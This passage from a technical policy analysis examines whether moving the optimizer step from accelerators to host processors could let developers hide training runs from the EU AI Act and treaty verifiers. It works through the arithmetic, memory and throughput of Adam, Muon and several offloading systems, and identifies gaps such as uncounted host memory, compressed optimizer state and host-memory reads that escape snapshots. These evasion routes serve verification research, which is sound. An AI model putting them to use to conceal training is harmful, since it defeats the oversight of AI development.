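The draft's rule on unmonitored hardware also has a gap. Any cluster with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. The memory limit of 1,280 GB is meant to prevent illicit training spread over several small clusters. The limit doesn't count host memory, which ZeRO-Offload uses to make up for a shortage of accelerator memory. A small undeclared cluster could therefore train a larger model than the limit suggests.

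The limit on computing power would still apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Offloading would not make training faster, so the gap affects the model's size more than the amount of training it could receive.

Under Article V, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as "non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware", because mixing them might make verification harder. An ordinary host computer is presumably ancillary, since the accelerators depend on it, but a separate hall of CPU-only servers might not be. Scher and colleagues do not consider this separation strictly necessary and accept that its inconvenience could outweigh the benefit.

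### What the treaty's inspectors may check

Article VII gives verifiers access to "total chip usage" at declared clusters. They may use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They can also require operators to declare their workloads and then re-run those workloads to check the declarations. The draft describes chip-use verification as insight into activities on "particular computer chips", a phrase broad enough to include a host processor.

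The technical body may also limit how the chips operate, for example by capping the bandwidth between them or how fast they compute. These limits would apply even if the verifier could not recognise an optimizer step.

Article VII also requires operators to power off AI hardware if the available methods cannot give enough assurance that it is free of prohibited activity. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that it stays off. The draft defines AI hardware as "all computer hardware for training and running AIs", which includes a host that computes weight updates. If offloading creates too much doubt about what the hardware is doing, the operator must therefore shut it down.

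| Text | Operative words | What defines training | Does the processor matter? | Would offloading change the legal result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" | Operations, with purpose deciding which count | No | No |
| Commission guidelines | "directly contributing to parameter updates" | Weight updates; for large models, also any contribution to capabilities | No | No, though a careless estimate could rise |
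| SB 53 and RAISE Act | "integer or floating-point operations" | Operations | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | "integer or floating-point operations" | Operations; for clusters, capacity | No | No |
| Commerce Department proposal | "train a large AI model" | The model's potential capabilities | No | No |
| MIRI draft treaty | "optimizes an AI's parameters" | Weight changes, then operations for the limits | Not for the definition, but the cluster rule counts only accelerator memory | Not for a banned run; it could breach the terms of an approved one |

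### From the legal definition to proof

These legal definitions therefore do not support Premise 1. Offloading could still make a violation harder to prove, depending on where the evidence comes from.

Under the AI Act, most of the information about training comes from the provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can request this information, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ansari found that the EU, the American order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them, so there was no check on the chips for offloading to defeat.

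Erben and colleagues suggest checking a provider's figure by comparing several estimates, such as those based on hardware, model design and energy use. They would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Offloading would not create a gap that large, because the model still has the same number of weights and trains on the same number of tokens, and any extra chip-hours would appear in the records. A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a provider could falsify all the inputs consistently. To detect that, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

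Cloud providers' records would be harder for a developer to falsify, unless the developer and the provider belong to the same company. If a customer had tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for long enough, Erben and colleagues would count that as evidence of a large training run. This evidence doesn't depend on the optimizer, but it gives only an upper limit on the size of the run. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation or have to enforce its law abroad.

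Offloading would matter most if an authority had only the accelerators' records and the developer claimed to have been serving a finished model. The records would contain no optimizer step, so the authority would have to rely on other traces, such as backward passes or repeated changes to the weights. In a case over a fine, the Commission would presumably have to prove that the training took place. Under the draft treaty, verifiers still in doubt could have the hardware switched off without that proof.

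## How much arithmetic and memory the optimizer step takes

Premise 2 is that the optimizer step is small enough to run on the host. Adam needs very little arithmetic and a lot of memory, which suits a host well. Muon, a newer optimizer that the developers of several large models have adopted, needs thousands of times more arithmetic than Adam, so the premise is much weaker for Muon.

### Adam's arithmetic

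Ren and colleagues give the code for the version of Adam that ZeRO-Offload runs on the host. At every training step, it does the following for each weight:

| Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Update m | 3 |
| Update v | 4 |
| Take the square root of v, correct it and add the tiny constant | 3 |
| Divide m by the result | 1 |
| Scale the quotient and add it to the weight | 2 |
| Total | 13 |

The code computes the corrections for m and v once per step and reuses them for every weight, so they add almost no arithmetic. Developers often shrink the weights slightly at each step and cap the overall size of the gradient. Together, these add about four operations per weight.

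For each token, the forward pass does two operations per weight, multiplying the weight by an input and adding the result to a running sum. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure. The backward pass does four operations per weight because it computes two gradients, each of which takes a multiplication and an addition. The first is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, −8 in the one-weight example. The second is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's input, −2 in that example, which the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. The total of six operations per weight for each token matches the European Commission's formula, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno, Stratos and colleagues, 2025) calls it the standard approximation.

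Adam runs once per step, however many tokens the step covers. With T tokens per step, the comparison is:

Adam's FLOP ÷ forward and backward FLOP = 13 / (6 × T)

Adam and the forward and backward passes take about the same amount of arithmetic when T is 2. In the one-weight example, with a single input per step, Adam did most of the arithmetic. At 8,192 tokens per step, Adam does only 0.03% as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes, and at one million tokens, 0.0002%. Large developers use many more tokens per step than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a maximum of 94.4 million for the larger one.

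If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, at one million tokens per step, Adam accounts for about 2 × 10¹⁹ of those FLOP. A single H100 at peak speed could do them in about six hours.

T must be the number of tokens processed per computed update, counting repeated updates separately. In the simplest setup, each accelerator repeats the same update on its own copy of the model. If 128 copies split a million tokens, there are only about 7,800 tokens per computed update, and Adam's share of the arithmetic rises back to 0.03%. ZeRO-Offload avoids the repetition by having each accelerator's process update a different part of the weights.

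### Models that use only some of their weights

The ratio grows in mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The forward and backward passes then work on a small part of the model for each token, while Adam still updates all of it. The ratio becomes:

(13 × total weights) / (6 × active weights × T)

Shah and colleagues mention a model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token, a ratio of 18. Going by its name, the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has about 80 billion weights and 3 billion active ones, a ratio of about 27.

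For a model with one trillion weights, 50 billion of them active per token, Adam needs 13 trillion FLOP per step. With 8,192 tokens per step, the forward and backward passes need about 2,460 trillion FLOP, so Adam adds 0.5%. With one million tokens, it adds 0.004%.

Standard Adam can't skip an expert that received no tokens, because its averages m and v still have to shrink towards zero, and the weight keeps moving while they do. In the one-weight example, m is −0.8 and v is 0.064 after the first step. If the second gradient were zero, m would become −0.72, and the weight would still rise from 0.501 to about 0.50167.

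### Whether the host can keep up

A host is much slower than an accelerator, so even a small share of the arithmetic can take noticeable time there. Lian and colleagues list peak speeds for three kinds of server. In the kind that Ren and colleagues used, an accelerator had about 60 times the peak speed of a host processor. In NVIDIA's GH200, which puts one processor and one accelerator in the same package, the accelerator is 330 times as fast, at 990 TFLOPS against 3 TFLOPS. At the GH200's peak speeds, Adam's 13 operations per parameter on the host would take about 9% as long as the forward and backward passes at 8,192 tokens per step, and 0.07% as long at one million.

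Memory slows the host down more than arithmetic does. To update one weight, the processor reads 14 bytes (w, m, v and the gradient) and writes 12 bytes back. The GH200's main memory can move 500 GB per second, so moving these 26 bytes takes about twelve times as long as the arithmetic. At 8,192 tokens, the update would take about as long as the forward and backward passes. At one million tokens, it would take less than 1% as long, or about 17% in the mixture-of-experts example.

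These estimates use peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and leave out the time to move gradients and weights between accelerator and host. They still suggest that the number of tokens per step matters more than the number of weights. Ren and colleagues also say that the host can become a bottleneck when batches are small. This is more of a problem for someone fine-tuning a model on one chip than for a developer training a frontier model.

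### Sixteen bytes per weight

Developers usually train in mixed precision, where the accelerator does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. The optimizer needs this copy because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small updates. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5 would leave it unchanged, even if this were done a thousand times.

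Ren and colleagues list what each weight needs in memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, the totals are:

| Stored value | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Weight, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| m, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| v, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The last three values belong to the optimizer and take up 12 of the 16 bytes per weight, or 840 GB. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, which the table leaves out. Ren and colleagues' limit without offloading was therefore 1.4 billion weights, although 32 GB divided by 16 bytes would allow 2 billion.

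With everything on accelerators, the 70-billion-weight model needs seven B200s with 183 GB of usable memory each. Moving the 840 GB to the host leaves 280 GB, which fits on two. ZeRO-Offload also sends the gradients to the host as it computes them, so only the 16-bit weights stay on the accelerators permanently. These weights take 140 GB, as they would in a server that only runs the model. The host then needs 980 GB of memory, less than the 1.5 TB in the server from 2021.

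Mixture-of-experts models benefit even more from host memory, because the optimizer keeps values for every weight, active or not. The model with one trillion weights needs 16 TB, more than the 13.5 TB of accelerator memory in Lucid Computing's pod. The optimizer's 12 TB would fit in the pod's host memory, so offloading could let a model of this size fit in a single pod, where limits on traffic between pods wouldn't affect it. At the 8 bytes per weight that Lucid Computing assumed, the model would fit without offloading.

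### Simpler and compressed optimizers

Plain gradient descent needs two operations per weight, one to scale the gradient and one to subtract it. It stores no m or v, so in mixed precision it uses 8 bytes per weight. Offloading it would free 280 GB for the 70-billion-weight model, a third of what offloading Adam frees.

A developer can also keep Adam and compress its averages. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021) stores each average in 1 byte instead of 4, which cuts m and v for 70 billion weights from 560 GB to 140 GB. The method divides the numbers into blocks and scales each block separately, so that one very large value doesn't reduce the precision of all the others. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, notes that this doesn't change what Adam tracks, but adds rounding errors and the work of converting the numbers. *Beyond Dense Adam States* (2026) uses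 8-bit Adam as its main point of comparison and describes newer methods that store each average in 2 to 4 bits.

Developers who run short of memory can compress the optimizer state instead of offloading it. Compression also means a verifier can less reliably estimate the size of a hidden model from the amount of free memory. With 8-bit averages and a 32-bit copy of the weights, training takes 10 bytes per weight instead of 16, so the same free memory could hold a hidden model 1.6 times larger.

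### Muon multiplies whole matrices

Muon works on the whole matrix of weights that connects a layer's inputs to its outputs, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. Muon keeps one running average of the gradients, much like m, so it uses 12 bytes per weight in mixed precision. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. In an averaged gradient, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, and Muon brings all the directions to roughly the same strength before updating the weights.

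It does this with a procedure called Newton–Schulz, which usually takes five rounds of matrix multiplication. With Shah and colleagues' settings, each round changes a strength x to 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70 after five rounds.

*Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster version of the procedure, gives the standard cost for a matrix with n rows and α × n columns:

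(20α + 10) × n³ FLOP

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, Muon takes about 2 trillion FLOP per step, or 123,000 per weight, compared with Adam's 13. The forward and backward passes take six FLOP per weight per token, so the ratio of Muon's arithmetic to theirs is 5n / T for a square matrix with n rows and T tokens per step. With 4,096 rows, Muon would do 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes at 8,192 tokens per step, 2% as much at one million, and 0.02% as much at 94.4 million.

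Muon's arithmetic is practical for large developers because they use large batches. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using Muon for most of the weights and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the rest. According to NVIDIA, developers also used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models.

| Optimizer | FLOP per weight per step | Compared with forward and backward passes, 1 million tokens per step | Running averages, 70 billion weights | All training values, 70 billion weights |
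|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2 | 0.00003% | None | 560 GB |
| Adam | 13 | 0.0002% | 560 GB | 1,120 GB |
| 8-bit Adam | 13, plus conversions | Slightly above 0.0002% | 140 GB | 700 GB |
| Muon, square matrices with 4,096 rows | About 123,000 | 2% | 280 GB | 840 GB |

Measurements on accelerators show that Muon's cost varies a great deal with the set-up:

- *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts the procedure at between 2% and 17% of total training time. The faster version cuts the time for this part by 40 to 50%.
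- *Spectral Allocation* (2026) timed a model with one billion weights on a single accelerator, where Newton–Schulz took 8.8% of each step.
- NVIDIA trained Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 accelerators. With Muon, each one averaged 1,080 TFLOPS, of which 51 went to the optimizer. The remaining 1,029 were 2% less than the 1,051 it managed with AdamW.

Muon needs the whole matrix in one place, but large training runs usually spread each matrix over several accelerators. *DMuon* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, measured the optimizer's time for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight accelerators. When every accelerator collected the full matrix and repeated the same calculation, the optimizer took 3.5 of the 5.9 seconds in each step. Assigning each matrix to a single accelerator and using faster code cut the optimizer's time to 0.2 seconds. *DMuon* reports that the remaining slowdown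 relative to AdamW is at most 2% on average, but a simple average of its 24 published results is 3.3%.

Muon would be hard to run on a host. If the host were 330 times slower than the accelerator, as in the GH200, Newton–Schulz on the host would take almost seven times as long as the forward and backward passes at one million tokens per step. At 94.4 million tokens per step it would take about 7% as long, which might be tolerable. But for a mixture-of-experts model with 20 times as many total weights as active ones, that would rise to about 140%, if its matrices were the same size.

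The developer could keep the averages on the host and leave the matrix multiplication on the accelerator, but then part of the optimizer step would stay on the inspected chip. The developer could also go back to Adam, but that may waste computing. *DMuon* and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* both cite earlier work in which Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW for similar results. The advantage may be smaller in some runs. Shah and colleagues found that models with 1, 2 and 4 billion weights each needed around 2 billion more tokens with AdamW to reach the same loss. If the gap stayed at around 2 billion tokens for larger models, it would hardly matter in a run of trillions of tokens.

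Some developers avoid Adam because of its memory use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that using Adam for a newly added group of weights would have substantially increased optimizer-state memory. For those weights, DeepSeek instead used a method that keeps a single running average, and found that it also trained the model better.

### What an operation count can see

A verifier who adds up an accelerator's operations can't tell whether Adam ran there. Even at 8,192 tokens per step, Adam's contribution is about a thousand times smaller than the 30% error that the Commission allows in an estimate of training compute. This verifier therefore loses no information if Adam moves to the host.

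Muon's share is larger, at almost 5% of the accelerators' operations in NVIDIA's test with Kimi K2. That is still much smaller than the 50% that repeated operations added in Scher and Thiergart's example. Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, as do the forward and backward passes, so a total operation count can't distinguish them. The verifier would need a much more detailed record, showing which matrices the chip multiplied and when.

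## How the optimizer step is moved to the host

ZeRO-Offload puts the whole optimizer step on the host, along with all the state it uses. Ren and colleagues chose this division by representing one training step as a graph and working out where to cut it in two. Several later designs leave part of the optimizer step on the accelerator to speed up training.

### Where to cut the graph

The graph has nodes for stored data and for calculations. The stored data are the five values that mixed-precision training keeps for each weight: the 16-bit weight, the 16-bit gradient, the 32-bit weight, m and v. The calculations are the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, which includes rounding each new 32-bit weight to 16 bits. Arrows join each calculation to the data it reads and writes. For a model with M weights, an arrow carries 2M bytes per step for 16-bit values and 4M bytes for 32-bit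 values.

An offloading plan divides this graph between the accelerator and the host, and every arrow that crosses the division represents traffic between them. Ren and colleagues narrow down the possible divisions by considering arithmetic, then traffic, then memory.

The forward and backward passes stay on the accelerator because their arithmetic grows with the number of examples. Adam's arithmetic doesn't, so it can move to the host. Muon's doesn't either, though a host would struggle to run it, but Ren and colleagues designed their plan for Adam in mixed precision.

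Training is a loop in which weights produce gradients and gradients produce new weights, so splitting it between the accelerator and the host requires at least two transfers per step, one in each direction. Each transfer carries at least 2 bytes per weight, so the minimum traffic is **4 bytes per weight per step**. ZeRO-Offload reaches this minimum by sending 2 bytes of gradient to the host and 2 bytes of new weight back.

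Two other cuts show how a plan can miss the minimum:

- If the update runs on one side and m, v or the 32-bit weight is on the other, the line crosses at least one 4M arrow and one 2M arrow. The traffic is at least 6 bytes per weight.
- If the 16-bit weights are on the host, the accelerator has to read them for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. With the gradients, that also makes 6 bytes.

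The full-precision state therefore has to stay where the update runs, and the 16-bit weights where the forward and backward passes run. Separating the state from the update increases traffic. An older system called L2L stores the state on the host but runs the optimizer on the accelerator, one layer at a time. Ren and colleagues put its traffic at 28 bytes per weight, seven times ZeRO-Offload's. Moving the 12 bytes of state in and back out would account for 24 of the 28.

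*Elixir* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same 4 bytes for ZeRO-Offload's kind of plan. When the weights are also on the host, it gives 8 bytes, while Ren and colleagues' graph implies 6. In *ZenFlow*, Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. At every step, 14 GB of gradients went to the host and 14 GB of weights came back.

The minimum applies to plans that move a whole set of values and send gradients and weights across the link as 16-bit numbers. A developer who offloads the state for only half of the weights sends half as much data, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

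### Four placements and a misprint

With the other choices settled, only the 16-bit gradients and the update with its 32-bit state can still go on either side. Ren and colleagues list the four combinations and the accelerator memory that each one needs:

| 16-bit gradients | Update and 32-bit state | Accelerator memory, as printed | Saving, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Accelerator | 16M bytes | 1x |
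| Host | Accelerator | 14M bytes | 1.14x |
| Accelerator | Host | 4M bytes | 4x |
| Host | Host | 4M bytes | 8x |

The first row is ordinary training, which sends nothing across the link. Each of the others sends 4 bytes per weight per step, so the choice between them depends on memory. The second row is not worthwhile, because it sends the gradients to the host and back for the update just to save 2 bytes of memory per weight. The last row, which ZeRO-Offload uses, saves the most.

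The last row should read 2M bytes, not the 4M printed in both the preprint and the published version. An eightfold saving on 16M bytes leaves 2M, and only the 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each, remain on the accelerator. For a model with 70 billion weights, a verifier who relied on the printed figure would expect an offloaded run to take up 280 GB of accelerator memory instead of 140 GB.

In practice, accelerator memory use can still be nearer 4M. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* that the DeepSpeed library's version of ZeRO-Offload needs accelerator memory for gradients as well as weights.

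### One step in order

In the published design, a training step on one accelerator goes as follows:

1. The accelerator runs the forward pass with the 16-bit weights it already holds. No weights or gradients cross the link.
2. The backward pass starts at the last layer and works towards the first. As soon as the accelerator has the gradients for a few weights, it copies them to the host and frees the space. The copying overlaps with the calculation for the remaining layers.
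3. After the backward pass, the host updates m, v and the 32-bit weights. It works through them in blocks and spreads the work over many processor cores.
4. While the host updates one block, it rounds the weights of the previous block to 16 bits and copies them to the accelerator.
5. When the new weights have arrived, the accelerator starts the next forward pass.

In the one-weight example, the accelerator sends the gradient −8 to the host. The host computes m = −0.8 and v = 0.064, which the accelerator never holds, and the new weight w = 0.501. The accelerator receives w in a 16-bit format whose values near 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, so it gets about 0.50098. After the second step, the host has 0.50127 and the accelerator gets 0.50146. These rounding errors don't build up because the host always continues from its own, more precise copy.

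Because of rounding, the accelerator's copy of a weight can also stay the same for several steps while the host's copy slowly changes. The host still sends every weight back at every step, including those whose rounded values have not changed.

### Many accelerators, one copy of the state

ZeRO-Offload gives each accelerator's process its own share of the weights to update, so the host needs only one copy of the state. Every accelerator still holds all the 16-bit weights and processes its own examples.

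On the sixteen-accelerator server that Ren and colleagues used, each accelerator would hold all 20 GB of a 10-billion-weight model and be assigned 625 million of the weights. During the backward pass, the accelerators average their gradients with one another. Each then sends the host the averaged gradients for its share, which take up 1.25 GB, and later receives 1.25 GB of new weights. Finally, the accelerators exchange the new weights until all sixteen have the full set.

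The total traffic to and from the host is 40 GB per step, regardless of the number of accelerators. If every accelerator offloaded a complete optimizer step, the traffic would be 640 GB, and the state would take up 1.9 TB, more than the server's 1.5 TB of main memory. Adding servers divides the same fixed amount of updating among more hosts, so each has less to do.

The accelerators still exchange gradients with one another, so that candidate mark of training remains.

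Each accelerator needs room for a full set of 16-bit weights unless the developer splits the model, so adding accelerators does not by itself allow a larger model. Ren and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on the sixteen accelerators by dividing it into eight parts, which left each accelerator with about 17.5 GB of weights.

### Updating one step late

Ren and colleagues offer an option that lets the accelerator continue with slightly old weights in runs with few examples per step, where the wait for the host is longest.

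Training runs normally at first. At some step N, the accelerator sends its gradients to the host and leaves the weights unchanged. During step N + 1, the host uses those gradients to compute the weight update while the accelerator runs its forward and backward passes. From then on, each step uses weights that lack the most recent update.

If the delay began at the first step of the one-weight example, the accelerator would process the second input with w = 0.5 instead of 0.501, and the gradient would be 4 instead of 4.008. After the host applied both gradients, the weight would be 0.50127 to five decimal places, with or without the delay. Early in a real run, gradients can change quickly between steps, which makes old weights more harmful. Ren and colleagues therefore switched the delay on after 40 steps.

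They tested the effect of the delay on GPT-2 and BERT-large, two language models that are small by current standards. GPT-2 learned slightly more slowly than in ordinary training between about steps 2,000 and 5,000, then caught up and matched it for the rest of the 100,000 steps. BERT-large, fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset, reached a final score of 92.8 with and without the delay.

With the delay, 4 bytes per weight still cross the link at each step, but the accelerator no longer has a regular pause between steps.

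### SuperOffload and the last few buckets

Lian and colleagues designed SuperOffload for NVIDIA's GH200. The link between the GH200's processor and accelerator can carry 900 GB per second, half in each direction, compared with 32 GB per second in the server that Ren and colleagues used. ZeRO-Offload also runs on the GH200, but leaves the accelerator idle for 40 to 50% of each step.

ZeRO-Offload's host can't start updating weights until the last gradient has arrived and the host has finished its checks. Part of the wait comes from these checks, which need every gradient. Gradient clipping limits the gradient's overall size, which depends on all its values, and mixed-precision training also requires a check for infinite or invalid numbers.

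SuperOffload's host updates each group of weights as the gradients come in, on the assumption that they will pass the checks, which it runs during the accelerator's next forward pass. If it finds invalid numbers, it discards the update and the run skips that step. If the gradient was over the cap, it restores the earlier values and repeats the update with a smaller gradient.

Suppose the cap in the one-weight example is 1, so the gradient of −8 should have been clipped to −1. The early update gives m = −0.8 and v = 0.064 instead of −0.1 and 0.001. The weight is 0.501 either way, because the size of Adam's first step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The wrong averages would distort the second step, so the host has to restore m, v and w before it repeats the update.

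Starting early doesn't change the result of training, whereas ZeRO-Offload's delayed update does. When Lian and colleagues trained a model with about 175 billion weights, they counted many reversals in the first 1,000 steps but only 93 in the next 79,000.

Early updates can't remove the wait at the end of the backward pass. The backward pass finishes with the model's first layer, which is where the next forward pass begins. The accelerator is idle while that layer's gradients go to the host, the host updates the weights, and the weights come back. SuperOffload moves data in 64 MB groups, which Lian and colleagues call buckets, and it **keeps the last few buckets on the accelerator**. The gradients and optimizer state for these weights stay in accelerator memory, and the accelerator runs Adam on them.

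The number of buckets has to be large enough to hide one round trip to the host:

time to send a bucket + host's update + time to return it ≤ accelerator's backward pass and update for the buckets it keeps

Lian and colleagues use trials to find the best number of buckets to update on the accelerator for each model and batch size, but their measurements allow a rough estimate. A 64 MB bucket holds 16 million 32-bit numbers, and their host updates a billion weights in 0.082 seconds, so a round trip takes about 1.6 milliseconds. With 8,192 tokens per step and the accelerator at peak speed, the backward pass for one bucket takes about 0.5 milliseconds, so three buckets would be enough. At the lower speeds that real programs reach, one might be enough if the host has kept up with the earlier buckets. A model with 5 billion weights has more than 300 buckets, so the accelerator would run about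 1% of the optimizer step or less.

Such a small share hardly affects an operation count, but it means that SuperOffload does not move the whole optimizer step off the accelerator. The chip still runs Adam at every step, and its memory still holds m, v and 32-bit weights for those buckets, so a test for any trace of an optimizer on the chip could in principle find one. The developer could avoid this by sending every bucket to the host, but would lose some speed, since keeping the last buckets on the chip raised throughput by 14% in Lian and colleagues' test. The claim that only forward and backward passes remain on the accelerator describes ZeRO-Offload better than SuperOffload, its faster successor.

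SuperOffload also deliberately exceeds the 4-byte minimum, sending 32-bit numbers in both directions, or about 8 bytes for each offloaded weight. It does this so that the accelerator, which is much faster than the host at converting between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, can do the conversion. Sending less data is better only when the link is the bottleneck, and on the GH200, sending 16-bit numbers and converting them on the host took about twice as long.

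On the GH200, SuperOffload can sometimes also keep the 16-bit weights on the host and load them a part at a time. For a billion weights and four sequences of 1,024 tokens, the forward pass takes about 8.3 milliseconds at peak speed and loading the 2 GB of weights takes 4.4 milliseconds, so the loading can take place in the background. Keeping the weights on the host helps most when the sequences are very long. Lian and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, but 2 TB for the intermediate results from a sequence of a million tokens.

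Lian and colleagues have built SuperOffload into DeepSpeed, starting with version 0.18.0, and users can turn it on with one line in a settings file.

### Other designs that split the update

ZenFlow, a system by Lan and colleagues, divides the optimizer step by importance instead of by position in the model. While training a small language model, they found that the largest 1% of the gradients accounted for about 90% of the gradient's overall size. These gradients clustered in a few columns of each weight matrix, and the columns stayed mostly the same from step to step. ZenFlow updates the weights in those columns on the accelerator at every step. The host adds up the other gradients over several steps and updates the remaining weights less often. The accelerator doesn't wait for the host, and traffic between them falls by up to half.

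Like the delayed update, ZenFlow changes the training itself, because it updates most weights only every few steps. Lan and colleagues report no loss of accuracy in the fine-tuning they tested. From a verifier's perspective, ZenFlow keeps more of the work on the accelerator than SuperOffload does, because the chip performs the most important part of every update.

Huang and colleagues object that ZeRO-Offload sends all the optimizer state to the host even when the accelerator has memory to spare. Their system, Elixir, measures the free memory before training and fills it by moving some of the state and updates back to the accelerator. An ordinary developer with spare accelerator memory therefore has a reason to move less of the optimizer to the host. A developer trying to hide training would have to leave that memory unused or fill it with something else.

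### MemFerry reads the host's memory directly

MemFerry, a system by Yao and colleagues, speeds up offloaded training while leaving the whole update on the host. In ZeRO-Offload, the accelerator calculates only with weights in its own memory. Many accelerators can also calculate directly with data in the host's memory, reading it over the link. This is slower for most of the arithmetic, but the accelerator doesn't have to wait for a copy before it starts. MemFerry combines the two methods.

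Before training, MemFerry times each layer both ways and assigns it one of three treatments:

- The accelerator copies the weights into its own memory first, then uses them in both passes.
- The accelerator reads the weights from the host's memory in both passes.
- The accelerator reads the weights from the host's memory in the forward pass, then copies them in for the backward pass.

In a model with three layers, the accelerator might read the first two layers' weights directly from the host while the third layer's weights are copied into its own memory. That copy may be finished by the time the accelerator reaches the third layer. Direct reading works best for layers with many weights and little arithmetic, such as the embedding layer, a large table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. Layers that multiply large matrices do better with a copy.

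The software presents all this to the accelerator as a single model, which Yao and colleagues call a "shadow model". Each set of weights in it has an address in either memory, so the software can redirect the accelerator's reads of a layer by changing only the address.

A variant called GO-MemFerry applies the same method to gradients. The accelerator writes them directly to host memory, so they need no dedicated space on the chip. The user sets how much of the gradient to keep in accelerator memory, and the software picks the layers where direct writing adds the least time. When all gradients are offloaded, only some of the weights and the intermediate results remain on the accelerator.

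Direct reading still uses the link between host and accelerator. A layer that the accelerator reads from the host in both passes falls under the 6-byte cut in Ren and colleagues' graph, because its weights may cross the link twice and its gradients once. Direct reading also changes what the accelerator stores. In ZeRO-Offload the chip holds a complete set of current weights, so snapshots like those in Shavit's design would still work. With MemFerry, a snapshot of accelerator memory could miss whole layers. The same is true of DeepSpeed's ZeRO-Infinity, a successor to ZeRO-Offload that can keep all the weights on the host or on disk. A verifier who relies on snapshots would have to include the host's memory.

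Yao and colleagues also adapted MemFerry to Huawei's CloudMatrix384, in which fast links connect the accelerators to one another. Part of the data from the host goes to a neighbouring accelerator, which forwards it to the one that needs it, so a meter on one accelerator's link to the host would record only part of that accelerator's traffic with the host. In this test, four of the eight accelerators trained the model and the other four relayed data. Their other tests used models with up to 6.7 billion weights on two older kinds of NVIDIA accelerator, so the method has not been tested at anything near frontier scale.

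All four systems in the table leave the forward and backward passes on the accelerator.

| System | What left the accelerator | What stayed on it | What must come back every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | Gradients, m, v, 32-bit weights and the whole update | All 16-bit weights; exchange of gradients between accelerators | New 16-bit weights, 2 bytes each; one step late with the delayed update |
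| SuperOffload | The same, except for the last few buckets | Usually the 16-bit weights; gradients, state and update for the last buckets | New 32-bit weights, 4 bytes each, for all but the last buckets |
| ZenFlow | Gradients and update for the less important weights | 16-bit weights; update for the most important weights | No weights on most steps; new values for the less important weights every few steps |
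| MemFerry | Optimizer state, the whole update and the weights of some layers; in GO-MemFerry, gradients too | Copies of the other layers' weights | New weights for every layer, which the accelerator either copies in or reads from the host's memory |

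## What optimizer offloading costs in throughput

Premise 3, that moving the optimizer step to the host slows training little, holds for only some training runs. Measured results range from a training step that takes 14 times as long to a run that is 67% faster than one without offloading. Much of the difference comes from the number of tokens per step, because the host's work per step is the same however many tokens the accelerators process. Offloading Adam would probably slow a very large run by a few percent or less if all its hosts share the update. This is an extrapolation, because the measurements stop far short of frontier scale.

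### How fast a host runs Adam

Ren and colleagues timed Adam by itself on their V100 server. For 10 billion weights, a V100 took 1.00 second and the host took 2.57 seconds using ZeRO-Offload's version of Adam. PyTorch's CPU version took 14.76 seconds on the same host. ZeRO-Offload's version was faster because it made better use of the processor's many cores and its vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once.

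The V100 figure slightly overstates the accelerator's speed. A V100 can't hold the optimizer state for 10 billion weights, so Ren and colleagues took the time from L2L, which copies the state from the host one layer at a time. The 1.00 second must leave out that copying, since 120 GB of state would take almost 4 seconds to cross the link in one direction.

Other researchers have timed Adam on other hosts. One system they tested, *Deep Optimizer States* (2024), divides the update between the host and the accelerator.

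| Measurement | Processor | Billion weights per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, PyTorch's Adam | Two Intel Xeons | 0.7 |
| Lan and colleagues, ZeRO-Offload's Adam | Host with 128 threads in use | 1.5 |
| *Deep Optimizer States* | Host with 88 Xeon cores | 2 |
| Ren and colleagues, ZeRO-Offload's Adam | Two Intel Xeons | 3.9 |
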